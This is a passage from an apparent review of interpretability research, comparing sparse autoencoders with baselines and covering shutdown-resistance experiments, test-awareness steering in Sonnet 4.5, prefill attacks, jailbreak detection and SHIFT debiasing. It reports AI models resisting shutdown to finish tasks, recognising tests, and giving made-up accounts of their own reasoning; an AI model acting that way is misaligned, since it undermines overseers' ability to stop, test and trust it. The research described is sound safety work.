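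They then read the model's reasoning. In the version that warned the model about the shutdown, the model wrote in every failure that it needed to finish its main task, or at least save its progress. This suggested that the prompt hadn't made clear to the model which instruction took priority. If so, a clearer prompt should remove the behaviour, and they tested this over 1,000 episodes per version.

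| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until it happens | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Given the clarified prompts, two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied fully over 500 episodes. The team stopped there because it had planned to try more elaborate methods only if the simple ones failed.

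*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade's follow-up study, found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance of OpenAI's models but often did not end it. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, and found that obedience depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than their own. They argue that behaviour this sensitive to wording is poor evidence of a strong preference for self-preservation, though they accept that a mild one remains possible and don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

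A commenter on the post raised a deeper objection. Safety researchers have long worried that AI systems will resist shutdown because staying on is useful for almost any goal. A model that resists in order to finish its maths is already reasoning that way, and a clear order may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. The clarified prompt can't settle this, because both explanations predict full compliance. The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that the model values its survival for its own sake, since such a model should still have resisted after handing in its answers. Nobody tried white-box methods here, so the study shows that they weren't needed to fix the behaviour, but not whether they could have distinguished the two explanations that predict full compliance.

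### Ambitious work and the missing successes

The Google DeepMind team expects more resistance to its claim that ambitious reverse-engineering, like all other work, should be judged by its payoffs on tasks. The researchers don't want such work to stop. They call it one bet among several and say they would be delighted by a very complex method that verifiably worked. But they distrust long projects with no milestones. They think long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and they would want feedback along the way even if AGI were twenty years away. They say the objection that nobody can plan the biggest breakthroughs might be true, but they disagree among themselves about how much it matters.

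Smith and colleagues' last argument is that if SAEs were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard" to find convincing cases where they beat baselines. A single loss proves little, because nobody knows in advance which tasks suit SAEs best, but repeated losses on tasks that researchers picked as promising are stronger evidence that SAEs are not a big step forward.

Suppose, for illustration, that a transformative tool would win on half of such tasks and a modest one on a tenth. The transformative tool would lose five in a row with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3%, and the modest one with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. Five straight losses would then favour the modest hypothesis by roughly 19 to 1. The real evidence is weaker, because this calculation treats the losses as independent and the main studies shared models and SAEs. The few clear wins add little support for the transformative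 hypothesis, because Smith and colleagues found that they mostly came from niche settings with simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text).

The argument works against the hope that SAEs would transform interpretability, which had justified much of the investment in them. It is weak against the narrower claim that SAEs are useful for a few jobs, because the modest tool in the example also loses to baselines most of the time.

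### When a comparison matters less

Google DeepMind's team requires comparison with baselines chiefly of research that contributes a method. Research that contributes an explanation mainly has to pass a test of the explanation's predictions, though for safety purposes it should also explain something that matters.

In one project that the team supervised, researchers studied what a model learns from being trained to reason. They compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that the two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. Perhaps the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.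 It didn't matter how the researchers had first found the pattern, so they had little need to show that their way of comparing models was the best one. They still needed baselines for the combined model to judge how impressive its score was.

A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In an auditing game, for instance, investigators have to work out what hidden goal a model acquired in training. So someone can require that a method be tested on a task and still care mostly about explanation.

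The exemption for explanations covers less than it seems to, though. Google DeepMind's researchers think most safety-relevant contributions from interpretability are about methods, because today's models are too unlike future ones for most facts about them to be directly useful. Their example is a project on hallucination, in which they used SAEs and happened to find latents whose activity depended on whether the model had learned facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents confirmed the explanation, since it could make the model invent answers instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance about simple questions. But the team says the project mattered more as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration, which is a claim about a method. By the team's own rule, that claim needs a comparison with other ways of exploring, which the steering experiment doesn't provide.

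### A broader version of the demand

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make a similar demand of the field but count more kinds of benefit. They call research actionable if its insights about a model guide people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability. They rate research on two scales. Concreteness runs from a vague remark that the findings could inform safety research to an exact specification of what to do. Validation runs from an untested suggestion to systematic evidence that the action had a worthwhile effect. A detailed but untested recipe for a better training method would rate high on concreteness and low on validation.

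Google DeepMind's team judges tasks by their connection to AGI. Orgad and colleagues include tasks such as a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, a regulator checking compliance, or a developer trying to make a model more accurate, so the test depends on the task. An explanation meant for doctors has to improve their decisions in an experiment with people, and even one that is faithful to the model may fail because doctors can't understand it.

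The two groups mostly agree on baselines. Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve", and want to know how much a method gains over prompting or finetuning. Their definition already implies this comparison, because it requires decisions that a developer would not otherwise have made, and a decision that a good prompt would also have led to doesn't qualify. They also want evidence that a change works in other models and doesn't affect unrelated abilities, which a win on a single task might not show.

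Their examples show that interpretability is hard to score against its rivals, because some of those rivals drew on interpretability research. LoReFT, the finetuning method that came second to prompting in AxBench's steering test, belongs to a family of methods inspired by interpretability findings. Research on induction heads, components that help a language model learn from examples in its prompt, influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of network. Someone rating that research when it first appeared might well have rated it low on both scales.

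Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is valuable and don't require every study to be useful immediately. This makes their standard fairer but also easier to evade, since a researcher with no results can always say that the benefits will come later. To address this, they ask researchers to name at the outset the problem they eventually hope to solve and the people who could act on the findings. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, 21.8% of submissions drew a complaint from at least one reviewer that the work wasn't actionable enough.

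### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

The most serious difficulty for the pragmatic view is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. The lie detector that catches only explicit admissions is a simple case. A subtler one comes from the Sonnet 4.5 work, where the researchers wanted to know how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is in a test. If they had searched for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they might have found one that just makes the model behave worse. Google DeepMind reports that Lindsey thinks optimising for misbehaviour would be actively bad. A safer target is to stop the model from mentioning that it is in a test, but several vectors do this completely without increasing blackmail, so that target can't identify the right vector either. The lack of a good target also complicates any ranking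 of steering methods on this task, including the one in which the single pair of prompts beat SAEs.

A proxy can also fail without anyone optimising too hard for it, because models change. The team recommends the prefill attack, a simple method in which researchers write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. It extracts secrets from current models very well, but a commenter on the team's post expects it to work less well on smarter models that try to detect it. If so, a method could lead on every proxy task of 2025 and still be useless for the systems those tasks were meant to represent.

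Google DeepMind's researchers know about this danger and propose several safeguards. They ask at the outset whether success on a proxy would change their minds. They also advise regularly challenging their own work by asking what the measure would miss and what would happen on different data. They replace a proxy that no longer fits, and they prefer behaviour that arises in real models to behaviour that someone has built in. When the best available proxy is very poor, they would usually rather wait for better models than study it.

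These are sensible habits, but they don't tell a team when to check a proxy, how, or who should do it. Two sympathetic reviews that appeared online in 2026 describe this as the main gap in the framework. The team wants proxy tasks because researchers are bad at noticing when they are fooling themselves, yet it relies on the same researchers to notice when a proxy has gone wrong. In most of engineering, failures in use eventually expose such mistakes, as when a bridge that passed its tests develops cracks. Here the goal concerns systems that don't exist yet, and researchers might discover the mistake too late to correct it.

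Researchers could close some of the gap by having people outside a project do the attacking, and by rerunning old successes on each new generation of models to see which methods still work. The commenter who worried about prefill attacks suggested training a current model to know about them and then checking whether the attacks still succeed. Google DeepMind's team considers models of this kind too artificial for open-ended exploration but good for studying one specific property, which is how the commenter would use one.

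None of this justifies going back to judging SAEs by their reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is also a proxy, and its connection to anything people want is much less certain.

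## The view that interpretability's value is finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues think the 2025 comparisons left out the job SAEs do best. In the tests that SAEs lost, researchers chose a concept beforehand, and the method had to detect it in a text, make a model express it, or remove it from what the model knew. In the studies where SAEs did well, researchers started from a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and used the SAE to find the relevant concepts. If Peng and colleagues are right, an SAE could lose on all 113 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks and still be good at finding concepts that nobody had thought to test for.

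Peng and colleagues have softened their argument since they first posted it in June 2025. The original title advised readers not to use SAEs to act on known concepts, and the title of the ICML 2026 version drops that advice. They now acknowledge newer results in favour of SAEs, including Arad and colleagues' steering experiments and Goodfire's filter for Rakuten, and say they don't mean to rule SAEs out for known concepts. These concessions barely weaken their case, which depends only on SAEs being good at discovery.

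They have also added a modest definition of "unknown". A concept is unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand that it is the answer to her question. She may know the concept of surprise and still not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. So discovery in this sense doesn't require an idea that is new to humanity. This makes the claim more plausible, but it also gives SAEs more competition, since a person or a chatbot asked to brainstorm might well have suggested surprise too.

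### Why a list of candidates helps

There are simple reasons why other methods do well when the concept is an input. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information about a concept that the activation lacks. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(c;\, f(x)) \le I(c;\, x),$$

where $c$ is the concept, $x$ the activation, $f(x)$ the sparse code, and $I$ the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In practice the SAE loses something, as it did on Smith and colleagues' unseen jailbreaks, while a linear probe works with everything. (This is a ceiling and not a forecast. A classifier with less information can still do better if what remains is easier to learn from, which may be what happened at Rakuten.) For steering, the obvious rival is a prompt, and developers have trained chat models at great length to do what prompts ask.

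But someone has to supply a concept before a probe or a prompt can be used. Suppose a newspaper has click counts for 10,000 headlines and wants to know what drives clicks. A researcher using probes would have to guess a concept, label headlines for it, train a probe, look at the clicks, and start again with the next guess. With an SAE of 5,000 latents, she can compute, for every latent, the difference in average clicks between headlines where it is active and headlines where it isn't. Say one latent stands out, with an average of 130 clicks when it is active and 100 when it isn't. She needs a label for it only at this point, and the label turns out to be "protests or acts of dissent", a concept she didn't have to think of in advance.

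For this to work, the list must be short enough to search and precise enough to give a useful answer. According to Peng and colleagues, older methods of text analysis are less precise because counts of words and broad topics miss much of what a text expresses. The raw entries of an activation contain more information, but each means little on its own. A concept bottleneck model has units that stand for concepts, but a person or a language model has to choose those concepts before training, whereas an SAE learns its list from the data.

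Peng and colleagues give several examples of this kind of search. One study used SAEs to compare two sizes of the language model OLMo 2, and found that the larger was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". It is hard to think of testing for archaic spelling, though the test itself would have been easy. Another study looked for what predicts human preferences in chatbot training data, and found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to mark down those that emphasised environmental sustainability. In biology, researchers have searched the latents of protein models for ones that predict whether a protein withstands heat.

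### Checking a concept after finding it

The latents are often unreliable, but Peng and colleagues argue that this matters less when they are used to suggest hypotheses. Suppose the protest latent is active on only half of the headlines about protests. A filter that relied on it would miss the other half. In the newspaper's study, the researcher needs the latent only to get the idea. She can then have people or a language model mark every headline for whether it concerns a protest, and compare the clicks again. By then, as Peng and colleagues put it, "the activations are no longer needed". If the effect disappears, she drops the hypothesis.

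She needs this check in any case, because if she tests 5,000 latents at the 1% significance level, about 50 would pass by chance even if none were related to clicks. The check should therefore use headlines that weren't part of the search.

Checking works well against false discoveries, but it can't recover missed ones. If the SAE has no latent for protests, or has one too insensitive to rank near the top, the researcher won't find that out by checking the top-ranked concepts. A social scientist with three solid findings about headlines can accept having missed a fourth, but a missed concept is much more serious for someone using an SAE for the sort of brain scan Amodei wants.

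The check is also harder when the concept concerns a model's processing. People can tell whether a headline is about a protest by reading it, but they can't tell by reading a model's output whether the model already represented a certain word three words before writing it. To find out, researchers have to change the model's activations and observe the effect, as in the two discoveries that follow.

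### Names a model recognises

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) reports the hallucination project that Google DeepMind's team cites as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration.

They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about each, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. Then they ran the names through Gemma Scope's SAEs and gave each latent $j$ a score,

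$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f_j$ is the share of names in that group on which the latent was active. A latent that was active on every known name and no unknown one would score 1. Reversing the subtraction finds latents for unfamiliar names. To find general latents, they took each one's lowest score across the four types of name and picked the latent whose lowest score was highest. A latent scoring 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs would lose to one scoring 0.5 on everything.

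The best latents worked across different kinds of names. In the smaller model, one latent was active on both LeBron James and the song "Yellow Submarine". Another, for unfamiliar names, was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best latents were in the middle layers, and the researchers found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

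Ferrando and colleagues used steering to test whether the latent for unfamiliar names affects the model's behavior, since it could be active on those names without doing so. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined some of them. It declined nearly all when they turned up the latent, and far fewer when they removed the latent's direction from the model's weights. Steering could also make it refuse to say where LeBron James was born. When they turned up the latent for known names, the model gave a baseball career and a date of birth for the unfamiliar name Wilson Brown, but this latent reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions.

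They had to use a steering vector about twice as long as the activation they added it to. Adding a vector that large might disrupt a model whatever the vector's direction, so they repeated the experiment with ten random latents at the same strength. They also traced part of the mechanism. Attention heads move information between tokens, and certain heads normally retrieve facts from the name. Steering with the latent for unfamiliar names made those heads attend to the name less. The effects on refusal were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

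The latents were surprising partly because Gemma Scope's SAEs had learned them from the base model, before Google trained the chat version to decline questions it couldn't answer. Chat training seems to have used a signal that was already in the base model.

However, the study is a less clear example of finding an unspecified concept than it looks. The published search began with names sorted into known and unknown, so the researchers had already specified recognition by that stage. They could have used the same sorted names to fit a linear probe or to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. The comparison with random latents shows that the direction was special, but not that finding it required an SAE. The SAE helped discover the concept only if browsing its latents had earlier given the researchers the idea of sorting the names.

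A smaller experiment in the same study fits Peng and colleagues' description better. Ferrando and colleagues searched an older Gemma chat model for latents that activated differently on its right and wrong answers. The best one separated them with an AUC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable. The ordinary texts that activated it included news reports of shootings "for reasons unknown" and fires still under investigation. Ferrando and colleagues had hoped to find some sign of uncertainty, but they supplied only the right and wrong answers, and the idea of undisclosed information came from the search.

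### Planning a rhyme

The second discovery involved a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how it writes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second with "a starving rabbit". Because a language model writes one token at a time, the researchers expected it to improvise, writing most of the line before picking a last word that both rhymed and made sense.

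Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. This tool is closely related to the SAE, and Peng and colleagues count it as one. It learns to reproduce what some of the model's components compute, rather than to rebuild an activation, which lets researchers trace how one latent influences another. For each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph of the latents that contributed most to the output and worked backwards from the word "rabbit".

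Latents for rhyming with "it" were active at the line break before the second line, and they activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit". The model seemed to have candidates for the second line's last word before it had written that line's first word.

A graph of this kind describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model, so the researchers tested the idea on the model itself. At each token in turn, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and turned up a latent for "green" that they had found in another poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the words before the last one, so that they led up to "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. One poem began with a bot named Claude, and with "rabbit"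 injected the model continued "Who loved to chat like a rabbit", which ends with the injected word but rhymes less well.

The 70% result shows that the model can write towards a word someone inserted. The suppression tests are better evidence that it does so on its own, because they removed latents that were already active. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit the interpretation to the results.

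The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They couldn't tell whether the transcoder lacked the right latents in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Across all their work, they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their case studies "existence proofs" and say that the sample is biased towards what their tools can detect.

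Planning wasn't a new idea either. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence of it in language models, and anyone wondering how a model rhymes could list planning and improvisation as the two possibilities. They learned from the graph which one was correct in this case and where to look. Peng and colleagues stress how much this depended on precise latents. If the "rabbit" latent had been active on all animals, its activity at the line break might have meant only that the poem was about a hungry animal.

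Later work supports the finding without using SAEs. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It steers the models with the difference between average activations, and covers question answering as well as rhyme. For example, a model that is about to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first, so the choice of "an" can reveal the plan. Peng and colleagues would predict this division of labour, in which researchers use an elaborate tool to suggest the concept and a simple one to test it widely. The result also shows that a researcher who had suspected planning could have tested for it without a transcoder.

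Lindsey and colleagues' work on arithmetic is better evidence that asking the model, the obvious alternative, can fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, the other computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it to learn which method the model had used.

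### Interpreter models

Tom McGrath of Goodfire holds a broader version of the discovery view that doesn't depend on SAEs. He set it out in an exchange with Nanda about the Google DeepMind results, and Sam Marks of Anthropic copied the exchange into the comments under Smith and colleagues' post. McGrath prefers to talk about "interpreter models" because he cares about the goal, not the details of the method. Goodfire uses the term for models that turn another model's activations into something people can interpret, and has called SAEs the most successful class of them so far. McGrath is excited by interpreter models' use of unsupervised learning, which he describes as "the only way to actually learn something new".

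This view is partly right. A probe for harmful requests measures only harmfulness, so it would not show that the model had begun to recognise tests. To notice that change, a researcher needs a method that can find concepts she did not think to look for.

The claim is too strong if taken literally, though. Kantamneni and colleagues could find the wrong labels in CoLA and the ChatGPT detector's reliance on punctuation with an ordinary supervised classifier, and Google DeepMind's researchers investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning. People can learn something new from a supervised method by looking at its mistakes or applying it to data it wasn't trained on. McGrath's point still holds as a claim about scale, since unsupervised learning can give millions of candidate concepts to a researcher who started with none.

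Talking about interpreter models also means that if SAEs fail, a believer can discard them and wait for a better interpreter. That is reasonable for a research programme, but it makes the programme harder to refute, and critics already complain that the discovery defence came after the fact.

### A weaker claim than the original one

Nanda replied to McGrath that people had originally hoped for three things from SAEs. They wanted SAEs to find concepts nobody had suspected, to represent each one with a latent that was active exactly when the concept was present, and ideally to break activations down completely. His team's experiments tested the second and third hopes. He still found the first promising, but called it a weaker claim by itself.

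The three hopes come apart because the same activations can have several equally good decompositions. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique on Stanford University's website, points out that an SAE's features aren't uniquely determined even when it reconstructs every activation perfectly at a fixed level of sparsity. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every text in a collection is about one animal, a cat or a dog, which is either black or white, and that an SAE rebuilds each activation by adding an animal direction to a colour direction. Now add any vector $v$ to both animal directions and subtract it from both colour directions:

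$$(d_{\text{cat}} + v) + (d_{\text{black}} - v) = d_{\text{cat}} + d_{\text{black}} .$$

The reconstruction and the number of active latents are the same, but all four directions have changed. A researcher who wanted a list of what the texts are about could use either version, because the same four latents are active on the same texts. But a researcher who wanted to know which directions the model uses, or to steer with the cat direction, would have no way to choose between the two versions.

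Marks happily accepts the weaker claim. He treats SAEs as a fancy form of clustering that roughly links the clusters to what happens inside the model, and he thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. But he recognises that many people were excited about SAEs because they hoped for "enumerative safety", in which researchers would check an exhaustive and accurate list of what a model computes to confirm that nothing on it was dangerous. He thinks those people should revise their views substantially.

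Goodfire has also become more cautious. By May 2026 it was studying curved shapes in the space of activations, which a list of separate directions captures poorly. Goodfire still considers SAEs useful "so long as we remain aware of their limitations". It says finding such structures without supervision isn't enough, because researchers also need to know what the model does with them.

People who accept that SAEs discover things disagree about how valuable discovery is. Peng and colleagues concede that their distinction gives no reason to put more work into SAEs for someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts. They answer with a long list of open questions, such as what information from court hearings judges use when they decide on bail. Nanda leaned towards making discovery the field's central focus but saw good arguments on both sides. Marks guessed that finding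 unsuspected problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value, and expected more to come from overseeing what a model is doing where no data can isolate it.

The most awkward point for the discovery view is that other methods may suggest hypotheses just as well as SAEs do. A commenter who wrote as a member of the DeepMind team agreed that SAEs can suggest hypotheses, but thought it unclear whether they do so better than the alternatives, particularly black-box methods, which need no access to the model's internals and no expensive training beforehand. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, wrote that they "cannot discount" the usefulness of SAEs on tasks they hadn't tried. Some of the work on headlines that Peng and colleagues rely on compared SAEs with other ways of generating hypotheses, but in the studies of familiar names and of rhymes, no second team searched the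 same model without an SAE.

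## The view that the value lies in one tool for many tasks, including tasks without labelled data

Researchers train a linear probe to answer one question, and each new question needs fresh labelled examples and another probe. A tool that they train once and use for many questions could perform slightly worse than a specialised tool on each one and still save them a lot of work. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) defend such a tool partly on these grounds in *Activation Oracles*. They trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and point out that it needs no tuning for each new task.

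That argument is about saving resources. Marks makes the stronger claim that interpretability is most valuable where the labelled examples a probe would need are very hard to get.

### When a general tool pays for itself

Suppose a general tool costs $C$ to build and $c$ each time someone uses it on a new task, while the baseline costs nothing to set up and $b$ per task. After $n$ tasks the tool has cost $C + cn$ and the baseline $bn$. These are equal when

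$$n = \frac{C}{b - c}.$$

As a hypothetical example, if the tool costs 100,000 dollars to build and 50 dollars per task, and the baseline costs 250 dollars per task, the tool saves 200 dollars per task and breaks even after 500 tasks. An AI company that examines every model it trains might have that many tasks, but a researcher with a dozen questions won't. Comparing the two on a single task can't show whether the tool saves money overall, because that depends on the number of tasks, $n$.

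The formula applies only if both methods give equally good answers, and its result depends heavily on the baseline's price. If the baseline costs 60 dollars per task, the same tool needs 10,000 tasks to break even. The owner may also have to pay $C$ again for each new model, since an SAE describes only the model whose activations it was trained on.

Critics reply that prompting and probing are general too. A person can prompt an already trained model about almost anything they can put into words. Linear probes are trained the same way for every concept, and a language model can often write the training examples cheaply, as GPT-4o mini did for AxBench.

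Kantamneni and colleagues reused the same SAEs across 113 very different tasks, so their comparison was already a fair test of breadth. Adding SAE probes still didn't raise average performance. Those probes also needed the same labelled examples as the linear probes, so the saving per task, $b - c$, was close to zero, and no number of tasks would have made up for $C$. A general tool has to save its users some work that the baseline requires, most obviously labelling data.

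### Problems that come without labels

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovery, and most of the rest to "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". His main example is a model that reports what people believe when its developers want to know what the model itself believes.

Suppose reviewers mark a model's answers as right or wrong, and the developer trains it on those marks. The model could score equally well by working out the correct answer or by working out what the reviewers think. Both mechanisms produce the same answer whenever the reviewers are right, so you can't tell from the training data which one the model has learned. A linear probe fitted to the same data has the same problem, because "true" and "what the reviewers think" label the same examples.

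To separate the truth from popular opinion, the developer needs questions on which the reviewers are wrong and somebody else knows it. For some questions nobody knows, and the model's own answer would be most useful on those. An SAE might help because it learns its latents without labels. If the model has separate latents for the truth and for popular opinion, a person could look at what each latent responds to and see which one the answer depends on.

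### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues had already tried this on a small, artificial version of the problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which introduced a method called SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They first trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, it named the right profession 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender.

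SHIFT repairs such a classifier in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep those that matter. Here there were 67.
2. Have a person inspect each one, looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
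3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, now that most of the information about gender is gone.

No step uses gender labels or biographies of male nurses or female professors, but the person does look at ordinary text from a large public collection to interpret the latents.

| Accuracy on the balanced test (%) | Profession | Gender (50 is ideal) | Worst of the four groups |
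|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing, the main competitor, lets the classifier see only how closely a text relates to a list of named concepts. SHIFT did better, and with retraining it almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Selecting latents by human judgement worked at least as well as selecting them using the gender labels. The researchers also wanted to try SHIFT with single neurons instead of latents, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons.

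### Deleting the gendered words

The task turned out to be easier than it looked. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that much of the effect came from 10 latents right after the embedding, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with its neighbours. Zeroing only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, not far below the 88.5% and 76.0% from zeroing all 55. Zeroing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

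If particular words indicate gender, a person can delete them. The post describes removing pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and then training an ordinary probe. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group. This matched the results of SHIFT with retraining and did not require an SAE.

That figure comes from layer 1. Deletion gave 86.5% on layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used. Somebody with only the biased biographies could not have been sure that layer 1 was the better choice, so the figure may slightly overstate the baseline's advantage. Even so, a person with the same information as SHIFT's user can do about as well with tools that need far fewer resources.

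Marks conceded that the task was easier than he had expected, and said the result weakened his confidence that SHIFT would work on a harder one. He maintained that the conceptual argument still holds, because interpretability could solve problems of this kind when almost no other method has a chance. The only other technique he knew of that could work under the same assumptions was the concept bottleneck, which is arguably interpretability too. He wasn't sure that interpretability helps discover the link between gender and profession, but he was impressed that it could remove the link, once known, without any labels for gender.

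His reply is fair, since nobody can separate "what is true" from "what people think is true" by deleting a few pronouns. But the experiment was supposed to be evidence that SHIFT can handle such cases, and it no longer is. A commenter on the word-deletion post worried that SHIFT may have worked only because, on these biographies, it amounted to deleting words. If so, it would fail wherever deletion fails. The commenter saw "very weak evidence" that SHIFT works more generally, and credited it with a smaller advantage over deletion, since it can expose a misleading cue that nobody has noticed, while deletion requires knowing what to delete.

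The post suggests harder tests, such as using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception, or removing the features that lead a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) to favour flattery. It mentions promising follow-up results on more complex datasets, but describes the settings as still fairly toy. Researchers still use Bias in Bios, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that performs about as well as SHIFT on it, with fewer latents and much less computing time. The comparison methods include SHIFT, concept bottleneck probing and a linear probe, but not deleting the gendered words.

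### How often the labels are really missing

Another commenter asked Marks whether he expects such problems to arise in practice. The commenter doubted they would if people put as much effort into creating data as they would otherwise put into interpretability.

Two cases from earlier in the debate support the doubt, because missing data wasn't an absolute barrier in either. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to isolate Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. Goodfire couldn't train on Rakuten's private messages, so it made synthetic ones. The SAE probes did best there, which also gives Marks some support, since latents may help when data is imperfect.

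The example about beliefs is harder to answer. A developer can write questions that most people get wrong and experts get right, and train a probe on the difference. But the probe may have learned to detect what experts think, in which case it would fail on questions that experts also get wrong, and no one could catch the failure by checking the answers. Reading latents doesn't obviously avoid this problem, because a person who labels a latent "true statements" has also seen only examples whose truth somebody knows. Marks has identified a real gap in what labelled data can do, but there is little evidence so far that SAEs fill it.

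### Training a model to answer the questions

Most recent work on general tools has moved away from asking people to read latents. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes training an assistant to do the interpreting. The paper's reasoning is that the assistant can be trained to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and researchers can get the correct answers by running the model, so they can train at almost any scale. This approach is now known as scalable end-to-end interpretability.

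The assistant has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder resembles a TopK SAE and reduces each activation of Llama 3.1 8B to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. The decoder is a copy of Llama with some added trainable weights. It receives only those concepts and a question in plain English. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to pass on information that is useful for many questions.

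The first stage of training uses unlabelled web passages, each cut into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. In a second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as the user's job.

Huang and colleagues then tested the assistant on tasks it hadn't been trained for. One was recognising that a jailbreak was about to succeed. When the harmful request was disguised as part of a dream, the assistant mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. The other methods included asking Llama directly and LatentQA, an earlier activation reader without the sparse list of concepts. In another task, Llama received a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime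 numbers. When asked afterwards whether it had used any shortcuts, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation, whereas the activation readers usually revealed the shortcut.

The hint task needed a stronger baseline, because the shortcut was written in the user's message and a separate language model might have found it by reading the message, without any activations. The sparse list also sometimes hurt. Removing it more than tripled performance on one of the three jailbreaks, and the assistant without it was the best at revealing hints.

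The list does give people a way to check an answer. The decoder was asked whether Llama, when refusing a harmful request, was more concerned about the user or itself. It mentioned legal liability about half the time, and a concept related to legal matters was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But that concept's label also covers full stops, so the 48 cases are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. SAEs also remain useful. When the researchers injected a known concept into Llama's activations, an SAE's latents identified it more reliably than the assistant's own concepts did.

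### Activation oracles on many tasks

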